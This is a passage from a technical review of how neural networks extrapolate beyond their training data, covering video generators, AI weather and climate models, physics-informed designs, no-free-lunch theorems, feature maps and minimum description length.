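In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, leaving a gap in between. When the first frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. The errors mostly disappeared when they narrowed the gap. For collisions, they left out square regions of the plane whose axes are the two balls' speeds. The models did well in squares surrounded by training data but badly outside the convex hull of that data. The hull is a useful guide to where the models fail here because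 only two speeds vary, unlike in the high-dimensional cases that Balestriero and colleagues studied.

The kind of error the models make suggests that they imitate the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one model on clips of fast balls moving from left to right, and another on the same clips plus their mirror images. Given a slow ball moving to the right, the second model sometimes made it turn round after the first three frames. The researchers suggest that the model treated a mirrored clip as the closest match, although the slow ball's velocity is closer to that of the fast balls moving right.

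They also tested which features determine the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that received the first frames of a red square turned it into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 such tests. In similar comparisons, colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four of them in each scene, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark physically implausible videos:

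| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, trained combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos for 24 per cent of the new combinations. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than volume, although their table can't distinguish the two effects because both increased together. Every object and every kind of two-object collision in these tests had appeared in training, so the model had to recombine what it had learned rather than extrapolate.

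### Newer video models

Later work on larger models mostly agrees. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a scene's physical plausibility can be read from the internal states of video generators, even when the video they produce breaks the relevant law. This resembles the result for orbits, where information about the force could be read from the network but the network didn't use it correctly.

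*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports an attempt to repair an open video model's output by fine-tuning it on 50,000 simulated clips of five basic motions, including free fall and a parabolic throw. Rewards for visual similarity to the true clips improved the picture but not the motion. Rewards based on Newton's laws improved all five motions, but in that case the law came from the designers, not from the data.

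Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, obtained a more favourable result without such rewards by fine-tuning six large pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated clips of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's motion. Before fine-tuning, none could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best model, Wan, had an average sideways error of 18.7 millimetres on new cases, less than one pixel.

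Because such an average can hide a missing law, Li and colleagues tested separately for three effects that become visible at increasingly wide swings:

- The lamp swings furthest when the shaking matches its natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
- The lamp rises as it swings out, because the rod keeps it on a circle. Five models reproduced this.
- Wide swings take longer than narrow ones. Five models reproduced this as well.

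A pendulum's period grows with its starting angle θ₀, in radians, as 1 + θ₀²/16 + …, so a pendulum released at 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees. This lengthening accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the squared displacement in the training clips. Li and colleagues measured the lengthening by releasing the lamp from rest without any shaking.

Five models lengthened the period correctly when given two seconds of true motion, but only Wan did so from a single picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, in three of four attempts with different random seeds. From the same picture, Hunyuan, which had the second-smallest error on ordinary clips, left the lamp hanging motionless. A model can therefore reproduce the effect of a law and still fail to apply it from a single picture.

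The pass mark was lenient. A model passed if its typical period was closer to the true period than to the period of a pendulum that never changes its timing, so at 60 degrees it could pass with a period 4 per cent longer instead of the true 7.1. The models may also have seen swinging objects in their earlier training. Li and colleagues did test moderately outside the training range, using rods from 0.70 to 1.76 metres long after training on rods from 0.81 to 1.51 metres.

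### Weather and climate

Forecasters can face inputs outside the range of their training data, because the most damaging storms and heatwaves are often stronger than any on record. They also learn little about a method from a single test on such an event. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained the same network 1,000 times, from different random starts, on noisy samples of the curve A·cos(Bx) + Cx + D between x = 20 and x = 40. All runs fitted the training data about equally well, but on the range from 0 to 50 the typical error varied from 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A researcher who retrains until the test result looks good could report 29. To prevent this, Kutz and colleagues propose that an independent referee keep the test data.

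In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network can forecast cyclones stronger than those in its training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, which forecasts global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. Both forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so an average score for global weather would not have revealed a difference. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

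Other versions were trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These showed some skill on category 5 cyclones in that basin, so the network could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This test is closer to the new combinations of Kang and colleagues than to their new speeds, because the region and the storm strength had each occurred in training, but not together.

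Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several leading AI weather models on real records of heat, cold and wind. The European weather centre's conventional model, which solves the equations of the atmosphere, had smaller errors on these events at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, so their forecasts were closer to the training data than the real temperatures were. Their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the old record.

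Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to represent individual clouds, but a neural network can learn the clouds' combined effect from a more detailed simulation. *Climate-invariant machine learning* (Beucler et al., 2024) showed that such networks extrapolate poorly to a climate warmer than the one they were trained on. Humidity is one reason. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so air that is 8 degrees warmer can hold about 70 per cent more. Warming therefore shifts the whole distribution of vapour amounts, and a network that takes them as input receives values outside its training data.

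Beucler and colleagues rescaled the inputs. They replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, the vapour in the air as a share of the maximum it can hold, which stays between about 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant rising air is, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries upwards. With these inputs, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. The researchers tested individual predictions, which is easier than running a network inside a climate model for years. The rescaling is a feature map, like the one that helped Xu and colleagues' graph network with gravitating bodies, but that one made the target linear, whereas relative humidity brings inputs from new climates back inside the training support.

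### Networks with built-in physics

Another approach is to put part of the physics into the network, so that it holds whatever the training data contain. A Hamiltonian neural network does this for the conservation of energy. It takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H(q, p), the energy, and the motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along any such motion, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0. H therefore stays constant for every input and every setting of the weights, apart from errors due to rounding and finite time steps. But H is the network's estimate of the energy, and that estimate may be wrong.

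A Hamiltonian network trained on a pendulum that never swings further than 10 degrees could easily learn the wrong potential energy. In suitable units, the true potential energy at angle q is 1 − cos q, but the simpler function q²/2 differs from it by at most 0.25 per cent over that range. If the network learns q²/2 and the pendulum is then released at 60 degrees, the network conserves its learned energy perfectly, but its predicted period does not lengthen as the real one does. After seven swings of the real pendulum, the prediction is half a swing ahead, on the opposite side. With tanh units the error can be worse, because the learned energy levels off far from the data and the predicted force falls to zero.

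Rocha and colleagues propose, as a general rule for such cases, that a predicted quantity inherits the limits of all the fitted components used to calculate it, and only those. Conservation of H follows from the equations alone, but the trajectory depends on the fitted H, so a network can conserve energy and still predict the wrong path. The built-in law can also be wrong for the system. The simulated lamps of Li and colleagues lose about 3 per cent of their swing to friction each period, so the swing halves after about 22 periods, but a basic Hamiltonian network would predict a swing that never shrinks.

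The other common designs differ in what they guarantee:

| Network | What holds for every input | What training still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | its own energy function stays constant | the energy function |
| Rotation-symmetric | if the input turns, the output turns with it | how the output depends on distance |
| Physics-informed | nothing | the solution away from the points where training checks the equation |

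A rotation-symmetric network that has learned a star's gravitational pull from planets on one side of the star also predicts the correct direction and strength on every other side. The symmetry doesn't help at distances missing from the training data, because the network still uses a fitted function for how strength depends on distance.

The training objective of a physics-informed network includes a penalty for violating a known physical equation at chosen points, so the network can learn the solution where there are no measurements. But the standard method requires the complete equation in advance (Gonzalez, 2026, *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery*). It also doesn't constrain the network where training doesn't check the equation. The activation function can also prevent the network from satisfying the equation. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero between its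 bends, so the network can't satisfy y″ = −y there except by returning 0.

Building in part of the law and learning the rest has worked in at least one relevant case. Lemos and colleagues (2023), cited by Vafa and colleagues, built Newton's laws of motion into a graph network, trained it on orbital data and recovered the law of gravitation. The laws of motion relate force to change in velocity but don't specify how gravity depends on distance, so that part came from the data. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues used did not have the laws of motion built in, and the forces it predicted followed no recognisable law.

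Gonzalez goes a step further in leaving things open. He fixes only the form of the equation, for example

ẍ + f₁(ẋ) + f₂(x) = external force,

where x is the position, ẋ the velocity and ẍ the acceleration. One small network learns the friction f₁ and another the stiffness f₂. For this form, he cites a proof that the data determine the two functions uniquely, which matters because a learned function can otherwise compensate for an error elsewhere in the model and reproduce the motion with the wrong mechanism. A known symmetry narrows the choice further. If friction always opposes the motion equally in both directions, then f₁(−ẋ) = −f₁(ẋ), and data on forward motion also determine the friction on backward motion. In tests on a chaotic oscillator and on an object that alternately sticks and slips, both with noisy data, adding such knowledge consistently improved the recovered equations. The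 symmetry says nothing, however, about the friction at speeds higher than any in the data.

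## Is the fault in the network or in the data?

Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples between −5 and 5 and continues along the tangent at 5. At x = 20 it predicts 175, and the right answer is 400. But now suppose the data came from a process that equals x² up to x = 5 and

x² + c·e^(−1/(x−5))

beyond it. The extra term starts so gradually that the curve has no jump or kink at 5, even in its derivatives. At x = 20 this process gives 400 + 0.936c, so with c = −240.5 the right answer is 175. The training examples are exactly the same as before.

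Infinitely many smooth processes match x² on the training range and differ outside it. Whatever a learner predicts for an input of 20, outside that range, one of them makes the prediction right. People who call the network wrong know that the data came from x², but the network received only the examples. On this deflationary view, a learner can't be blamed for picking the wrong process, because the data don't determine which one is right. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed for the same reason, and they proceed only after restricting the question to functions with an explicit formula.

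### The no-free-lunch theorems

A group of theorems from the 1990s seems to extend this view to all learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with the example of a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Someone predicts the outcome on each of three mornings, knowing only the earlier outcomes. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two errors in each of three others, and three errors in the remaining one. Every other rule has the same record, because each prediction is right for exactly one of the morning's two possible outcomes. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

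David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions of the No Free Lunch theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. If so, cross-validation, which picks the model with the smallest error on held-out data, is no better justified than picking the one with the largest. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends this to science, finding no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

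Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all histories as equally likely. Doing so makes each morning a fair coin toss, whatever happened before, and so assumes there is nothing to learn. They accept the weaker conclusion that no procedure going straight from data to predictions works in every situation, so each one has an inductive bias. Many standard methods also take a model, a set of candidate functions, as input. Learning theory can justify such a method relative to its model by showing that it does well compared with the best candidate in the set.

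### Two candidates are enough

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that extrapolation remains a problem even where there is plenty to learn. The no-free-lunch theorems lose their force once one assumes that nearby inputs have similar answers. That assumption lets a network fill in the value at 3.7182 from its neighbours, but it doesn't help at 20. Their own argument needs only two candidates, and both can be smooth and short. One example is sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

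x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, sin x and the polynomial typically differ by 0.0016, but at x = 3π, sin x is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Two processes are observationally equivalent if their typical (root-mean-square) difference on the training support is at most a stated tolerance ε.

Suppose that one of two such processes generated n measurements inside the training support, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues limits how well any method can tell from these measurements which process it was. For at least one of the two processes, the method gives the right answer with a probability of at most

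Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the formula for GELU. With 100 samples, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the limit follows in four steps:

1. The 100 measurements together are one point in a space of 100 dimensions. Each process predicts a location for this point, and the two locations are √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 apart.
2. Noise moves the point away from the true location, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction.
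3. The best method picks the nearer location. It errs when the noise carries the point more than halfway, 0.05, towards the wrong one, which is half a standard deviation.
4. The noise stays below half a standard deviation with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent.

Tossing a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. The limit on accuracy applies to training error, held-out error and cross-validation alike, because all three use the same measurements. It rises to 84 per cent with 400 samples and 98 per cent with 1,600, so more data inside the training range can settle the question if the gap is not too small.

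The gap between the right formula and a wrong one is often very small. For two numbers between 1.1 and 1.2, the formula 1.15·(x₁ + x₂) − 1.3225 typically differs from their product by 0.00083. With noise of 0.1, even the best method would need about 156,000 samples to choose correctly between the formula and the product 95 per cent of the time.

### Data just past the edge

A single measurement far outside the training range, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 6, would distinguish the two processes. Aguilar and colleagues work out how far past the edge of that range a scientist has to look. If the gap between the processes grows by at least r per unit of distance beyond the edge, then the root-mean-square gap over a strip of width δ starting at the edge is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width δ = √3·ε/r is therefore enough to make this gap at least ε.

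For a gap of 0.01 and r = 0.1, that width is 0.17, and a measurement in the strip is only about as informative as one inside the training range. On a strip ten times as wide, the typical gap is 0.1, as large as the noise. Eleven measurements there are enough to choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 1,080 inside the range.

Aguilar and colleagues tested this with 200 noisy measurements of sin x between −π and 0. They compared four linear regressions: one on sin x and cos x, two on powers of x up to the seventh or the ninth, and one on x alone. Cross-validation selected the sine and cosine model in 81.3 per cent of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. Selecting by the error on 100 further measurements between 0 and π gave the sine and cosine model every time.

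That strip is as wide as the whole training range, so the perfect score is weak evidence about data just past the edge. Aguilar and colleagues also tried narrower strips. The formula √3·ε/r gives a width of about 0.017 here, and at 0.02 the choice was right in only 57 to 69 per cent of trials, worse than cross-validation. It first did better than cross-validation at a width of 0.16, about 5 per cent of the training range, with at least 25 measurements. At 0.64 it was right 99 per cent of the time.

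### Feature maps as assumptions

Aguilar and colleagues argue that without data from outside the training range, the model's designer has to choose between functions that fit the training data equally well. A feature map, together with the type of model that receives the features, encodes an assumption about the process. Replacing x by the pair (sin x, cos x), called Fourier features, assumes that the process repeats every 2π. Replacing x and y by their logarithms and fitting a straight line assumes a power law, because log(x²) = 2·log x.

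They tested this with linear regression, an MLP of five tanh layers, and two pretrained networks, TabPFN and TimesFM, whose weights they left unchanged. TabPFN predicts a column of a table from example rows, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The table shows errors outside the training range as a percentage of the average size of the right answers, so always answering 0 would score 100 per cent.

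| Model | sin x: raw input → Fourier features | x²: raw input → logarithms | Exoplanets: raw input → logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | – → 0.0% | – → 3.2% | 63.1% → 3.8% |
| MLP | 155.9% → 0.3% | 85.1% → 83.3% | 79.0% → 60.9% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% → 0.1% | 80.3% → 85.4% | 70.3% → 27.6% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% → 1.0% | 77.7% → 28.3% | – |

The MLP was trained on the sine from −π to π and tested from π to 3π. Its error inside the training range was 0.3 per cent with either input, so that error did not reveal the roughly 500-fold difference outside the range.

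Fourier features work for every model because they map new inputs into the region covered by the training data. The sine and cosine of 20 are (0.913, 0.408), the same pair as for 20 − 6π ≈ 1.15. Logarithms leave the test inputs for x² outside that region, because the training inputs between 1 and 2 have logarithms from 0 to 0.69, while the test inputs reach 10, whose logarithm is 2.30. Linear regression continues its straight line to 2.30, but the tanh network levels off and TabPFN's answers stay close to its example outputs.

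The choice of logarithms also has to match the law. On the same range from 1 to 2, Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). Both are 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking the logarithm of y alone turns the exponential into a straight line, which linear regression extrapolated with an error of 12.8 per cent. The same method had an error of more than 9,999 per cent on data from x².

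The exoplanet data come from a NASA catalogue. Kepler's third law relates a planet's period T to its distance a from the star and the star's mass M by log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M + a constant. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–sun distance of their star, and tested on 481 planets up to 40 times as far out. Linear regression on the logarithms found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. However, astronomers calculate the distances of many planets from their periods using Kepler's law, so the catalogue probably follows the law partly by construction.

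Aguilar and colleagues also tried feature maps on tasks with no short formula. They trained a transformer to recognise protein-coding stretches of DNA in yeast, then tested it on other organisms. On the tuberculosis bacterium, it ranked a coding stretch above a non-coding one 46 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter rhythm, raised this to 75 per cent. An image classifier for tumours fell from 99.8 to 75.4 per cent on the same measure when the images came from a new hospital with different staining. Correcting for the staining raised it to 98.4 per cent. Standardising the colours of each image worked equally well, so the useful assumption here was only that overall colour doesn't matter.

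One can object that the designer supplied the answer, as with the gravity feature in the network of Xu and colleagues. The objection is fair for the sine, since sin x is one of the two features and training only has to copy it. In response to a similar objection, Rocha and colleagues argue that a network trained on raw inputs also has an inductive bias, but one that nobody can inspect or dispute. TimesFM, for example, had an error of only 8.9 per cent on the raw sine, but it also continued the Taylor polynomial as a wave, so it apparently favours periodic continuations whatever the source of the data.

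### When the right features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues stress that the right features are necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to suit them, as the MLP's failure on logarithms shows. In a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations, linear regression on that product extrapolated exactly, but an MLP with the same input had an error of 16.9 per cent. The MLP did better on sin x · cos 2x, with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. Its error was 2.5 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent for linear regression, which cannot multiply two features as the target requires.

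The training data must also cover the space of features. In one experiment the inputs were several angles, the target was the product of their sines, and the features were exactly right. With four angles, a network trained on 81 examples predicted worse than always guessing the average answer would, while one trained on 625 examples accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the answers. With six angles, reaching that accuracy took 15,625 examples. Accuracy was practically the same inside and outside the training range, so the failures came from too little data rather than from extrapolation.

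Slightly wrong features can be hard to notice. On a similar task with two angles, Fourier features with the right frequency gave a typical error of 0.008 both inside and outside the training range. With a frequency 10 per cent too low, the error fell to 0.004 inside the range but rose to 0.258 outside it. A frequency 10 per cent too high was noticeable in training, because the features repeated before the training range ended, which made different inputs look the same. When the target depended on four angles and only some of them had the right features, the results were worse than with no Fourier features.

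### A case in which the data did decide

The sine experiment supports the deflationary view less than it first appears to. It used 128 noiseless training points, so σ was 0 and Proposition 1 set no limit. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the two functions are fully identifiable in this case. With noise of 0.018 in each measurement, the limit for 128 points would have been 69 per cent.

The experiment was run twice, once with data from the sine and once with data from the polynomial, and each model's predictions were compared with both functions. One of the models was SINDy, a sparse regression method that fits a sum of powers of x and drops terms with very small coefficients.

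| Model on raw input | Source of the data | Error against sin x | Error against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression | polynomial | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
| Sparse regression | sin x | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| MLP | polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| MLP | sin x | 155.9% | 100.6% |

Sparse regression on powers of x recovered the polynomial exactly but failed on the sine, which no finite sum of powers can equal. Its squared training error, relative to the size of the answers, was about 10⁻²⁵ on the polynomial and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ on the sine. The same method with Fourier features had an error of 3 × 10⁻³⁰ on the sine. Anyone who tried both sets of features could have picked the right one in both cases from the training data alone.

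The MLP made nearly the same predictions whichever process generated its data, and those predictions matched neither process. If ambiguous data were the problem, one would expect a learner to settle on one of the two processes and be right about half the time. The MLP's predictions instead leveled off, as tanh units tend to, so the network is at fault here.

The noise in the experiment with x² and the exponential was too small to hide the difference between them. With 150 samples, a typical gap of 0.19 and noise of 0.2, the limit in Proposition 1 is almost 100 per cent. Inside the training range, linear regression had an error of about 1 per cent with the right logarithms and 3 per cent with the wrong ones.

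Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition doesn't constrain these experiments, but they argue that the ambiguity persists in practice, because cross-validation selected a polynomial in 56 of 300 trials. That may be a weakness of cross-validation, which measures only prediction error. A rule that also counted coefficients would probably have selected the sine and cosine, which need at most three, over polynomials that need seven or more.

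Data can also determine more than the deflationary view allows, because polynomials, exponentials, sines and their combinations are analytic functions, and two analytic functions that agree on an entire interval agree everywhere. The process at the start of this section is an exception only because it switches formulas at x = 5. Finitely many points don't determine the function, since adding c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x₁₂₈) to the sine leaves its value unchanged at all 128 training points, but the resulting formula has to contain all 128 x-values.

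### Dividing the blame

Rocha and colleagues hold that a network must meet two conditions to extrapolate. It must be able to represent the law (representability), and the training data must distinguish the law from the other functions the network can represent (observability). A ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the kink in |x| meets both conditions and extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three, they don't determine the other 47.

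Arithmetic units often fail to learn a law that they can represent. Rocha and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they blame most actual failures on representability because networks succeed as soon as they can represent the law. Aguilar and colleagues found similar failures in networks trained to label the steps of a sequence whose labels repeated with a fixed period. Training covered four full periods. With Fourier features of the right period, the networks made at most 0.2 per cent errors on the next two periods. A transformer with four trainable frequencies made no errors in training, but for a period of 64 steps its error beyond the training range averaged 66.7 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Those figures fit one perfect run and two complete failures. The network could represent the answer, but whether training found it depended on the random start.

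The data, the design of the network and its training are therefore separate questions. In the table, "decide" means that the data favour the true law over other short formulas.

| Case | Do the data decide? | Can the network represent the law? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ always 0.1 in training; ReLU network | no | yes | data |
| Product of two numbers from 1.1 to 1.2; 100 samples with noise of 0.1; multiplication unit | no | yes | data |
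| Product of two sums of numbers from 1.1 to 1.2, no noise; multiplication unit | yes | yes | training |
| sin x, 128 points without noise; tanh network | yes | no | network design |
| x² without noise; ReLU network | yes | no | network design |

Whether the training data determine the answer outside their range depends on what one already assumes about the law. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π. At a distance of 3, u is 9, and the function has the same value at u = 9 − 2π = 2.72, which lies inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. Someone who knows the period can therefore work out the answer at that distance from the training data, as they can for 56.3 per cent of the distant test points.

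An ensemble of six networks did about as badly on these points as on the rest, with average errors of 4.43 and 4.21 for a function that never exceeds 1. The networks' predictions differed from one another much less than they differed from the correct values, so their agreement was not evidence that they were correct. Someone who accepts the complete formula can also answer the remaining 43.7 per cent.

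### What breaks the tie for a scientist

Scientists face the same ambiguity, and one way they reduce it is to prefer short laws. Brevity favours x² over a process that changes its formula at x = 5, and sin x over a polynomial with five terms. But it hardly helps to choose between x² and 4^(x−1), and a law's length depends partly on the language used to write it. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), no set of candidate functions has an absolute justification. A scientist who searches among short formulas is therefore assuming, without a guarantee, that the law is one of them.

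Data from several environments can also help distinguish between rules that fit the data equally well, because a spurious correlation in one laboratory may be absent in another. But the environments have to differ in a way that separates the rules. If ten laboratories all measure x between 1 and 2, they provide more samples but none of the large inputs at which x² and 4^(x−1) diverge.

A scientist who can run experiments can take a measurement where the candidates differ widely. At x = 3, x² is 9 and 4^(x−1) is 16. With noise of 0.2, that difference is 35 standard deviations, so one measurement at 3 distinguishes them better than a hundred between 1 and 2. Training a network on a fixed data set doesn't allow this. Climate scientists often can't do it either, because nobody can measure a warmer climate in advance. Beucler and colleagues had to rely on physical knowledge instead when they chose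 relative humidity as an input.

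## Do these failures show that gradient descent does not find the shortest description?

The theory of causation gives some support to the preference for short laws. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) proposes that the shortest description of how several variables behave together consists of a separate description for each causal mechanism.

Suppose a switch is on half the time, and a measurement y follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on μ + λ when the switch is on and on μ − λ when it is off. Describing the cause first takes three numbers, because the switch needs none and the measurement given the switch needs μ, λ and σ. Describing the effect first takes five. The measurements alone follow a curve that depends on μ, λ and σ, and the probability that the switch is on, given a measurement, is

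½ · (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

which needs μ again and the ratio λ/σ². The two parts of this description overlap, and Janzing and Schölkopf reject it for that reason, since independent mechanisms should have no information in common. According to *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), one can infer the direction of causation by choosing the description with the smallest Kolmogorov complexity.

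A mechanism also stays the same when its inputs shift. If someone leaves the switch on 90 per cent of the time, the measurement still centres on μ + λ when the switch is on. But the probability that the switch is on, given y = μ, rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

This suggests an argument about neural networks:

1. The shortest description of the training data contains the mechanism that produced them.
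2. The mechanism stays the same when the inputs shift.
3. A learner that had found the shortest description would therefore extrapolate.
4. Networks trained on x² do not extrapolate, so gradient descent did not find the shortest description.

The trained network is not x², since it gives the wrong answer at x = 20. But the first premise is a postulate, though one that Janzing and Schölkopf motivate. The second covers less than it seems to, because in the example both positions of the switch had occurred before the shift and only their frequencies changed. The training data run from −5 to 5 and contain no answer for 20, so the mechanism carries over only if it is a single rule with no boundary at 5. Causal theory allows such a boundary, but choosing the shortest program rules it out, because "return x·x" is shorter than the same program with an extra clause for large inputs.

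The argument also doesn't establish why training missed the law. Perhaps the network can't express it, the objective doesn't reward short descriptions, the search doesn't reach the short solution, or the data don't distinguish the law from other rules.

### The length of x² as a network

A straight segment joining two points of y = x² that are h apart is off by at most h²/4. For an error of at most 0.01, the segments can be 0.2 wide, so 50 of them cover x = 0 to 10 and 5,000 cover 0 to 1,000. (Shifting each segment to balance its errors reduces this to 36 and about 3,540.) In a network with one hidden layer, each bend takes a unit with three adjustable numbers, so 5,000 segments take about 15,000 numbers, or 480,000 bits at 32 bits each. The program x*x takes three characters, or 24 bits, and works on both ranges. For d inputs and an error of ε, Rocha and colleagues give about ε^(−d/2) pieces,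 which for ε = 0.01 is ten pieces with one input and a million with six.

Depth shortens the network a great deal. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, builds the square from a tooth function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A few ReLU units compute it. Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, then four, then eight, and between 0 and 1

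x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64 − …

Each further layer doubles the number of segments. After rescaling, the network needs 6 such layers to keep the error below 0.01 up to x = 10, and 13 layers up to x = 1,000. But it still needs another layer every time the range doubles, and its weights must be very precise. Rescaling to 1,000 multiplies the result by a million, so an error of one part in ten million in the first layer can exceed the 0.01 limit.

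Kolmogorov's invariance theorem might seem to make the choice of language unimportant. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any object s satisfy

|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c.

To turn a program in B into one in A, a programmer can write an interpreter for B in A and put the B program after it. This adds the interpreter's length, which does not depend on s. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

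The theorem does not cover feedforward ReLU networks, because they are not a general-purpose language. They cannot loop, so none of them can interpret arbitrary programs. The difference in length between x*x and the shortest network therefore has no upper limit. With one hidden layer, the network needs 5 million segments to reach x = 1,000,000.

Where the theorem does apply, its constant is too large for it to settle much about a law as short as x². An interpreter of a few kilobytes is tens of thousands of bits long, so the choice of language can change which of two short formulas is shorter. In Odrzywołek's language, which has a single operation and the constant 1, e^x takes one operation and the shortest known formula for multiplying two numbers takes eight, although multiplication looks simpler in school notation. Janzing and Schölkopf note that their equations also hold only up to such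 constants, and for particular objects they leave open how large a difference must be to count. They also prove that, up to a constant, a description that starts with the effect is at most twice as long as one that starts with the cause. For a 24-bit law, that difference is far smaller than the constant.

### What the training objective rewards

Even if a network can express the law, other functions may score as well or better on the training objective. On data without noise, every function that passes through the training points has zero squared error, including the exact law. Weight decay distinguishes between these functions by the size of their weights, not the length of their descriptions. For example, suppose a network computes w·x, with a single weight w, and has to learn the identity function from inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5. Its mean squared error is (25/3)·(w − 1)². With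 a weight penalty of 0.01·w², the total is lowest at w = 0.9988, not at w = 1, which gives an error of 1.2 at x = 1,000.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares training objectives on a task that a known network solves perfectly. The task is to predict the next symbol in strings such as aaabbb, in which n copies of a precede n copies of b. Another a follows with probability 0.7 each time, so n has no upper limit and the network has to count. Lan and colleagues set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that one of its three memory cells goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b. This network gives the correct probabilities for every n.

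They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The training strings had n up to 21, and they chose the network with the lowest loss on strings with n from 22 to 71. That network handled every string up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it accepted strings with one b too few. Because it failed just past the range used to choose it, they had probably picked a network whose count drifted slowly enough to pass.

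They then scored the two networks with several objectives. One was minimum description length (MDL), which adds two lengths,

|H| + |D:H|.

|H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the cost of the data given the network, which equals the usual loss. The table shows the lowest value they found in the neighbourhood of each network, where lower is better:

| Objective | Near the perfect network | Near the best trained network |
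|---|---|---|
| Usual loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss plus 0.1 × absolute weights | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss plus 0.1 × squared weights | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only minimum description length favours the perfect network. With no penalty, the two networks tie. Another network, trained without early stopping, had a slightly lower loss of 0.357 because it had fitted the accidental frequencies in the sample.

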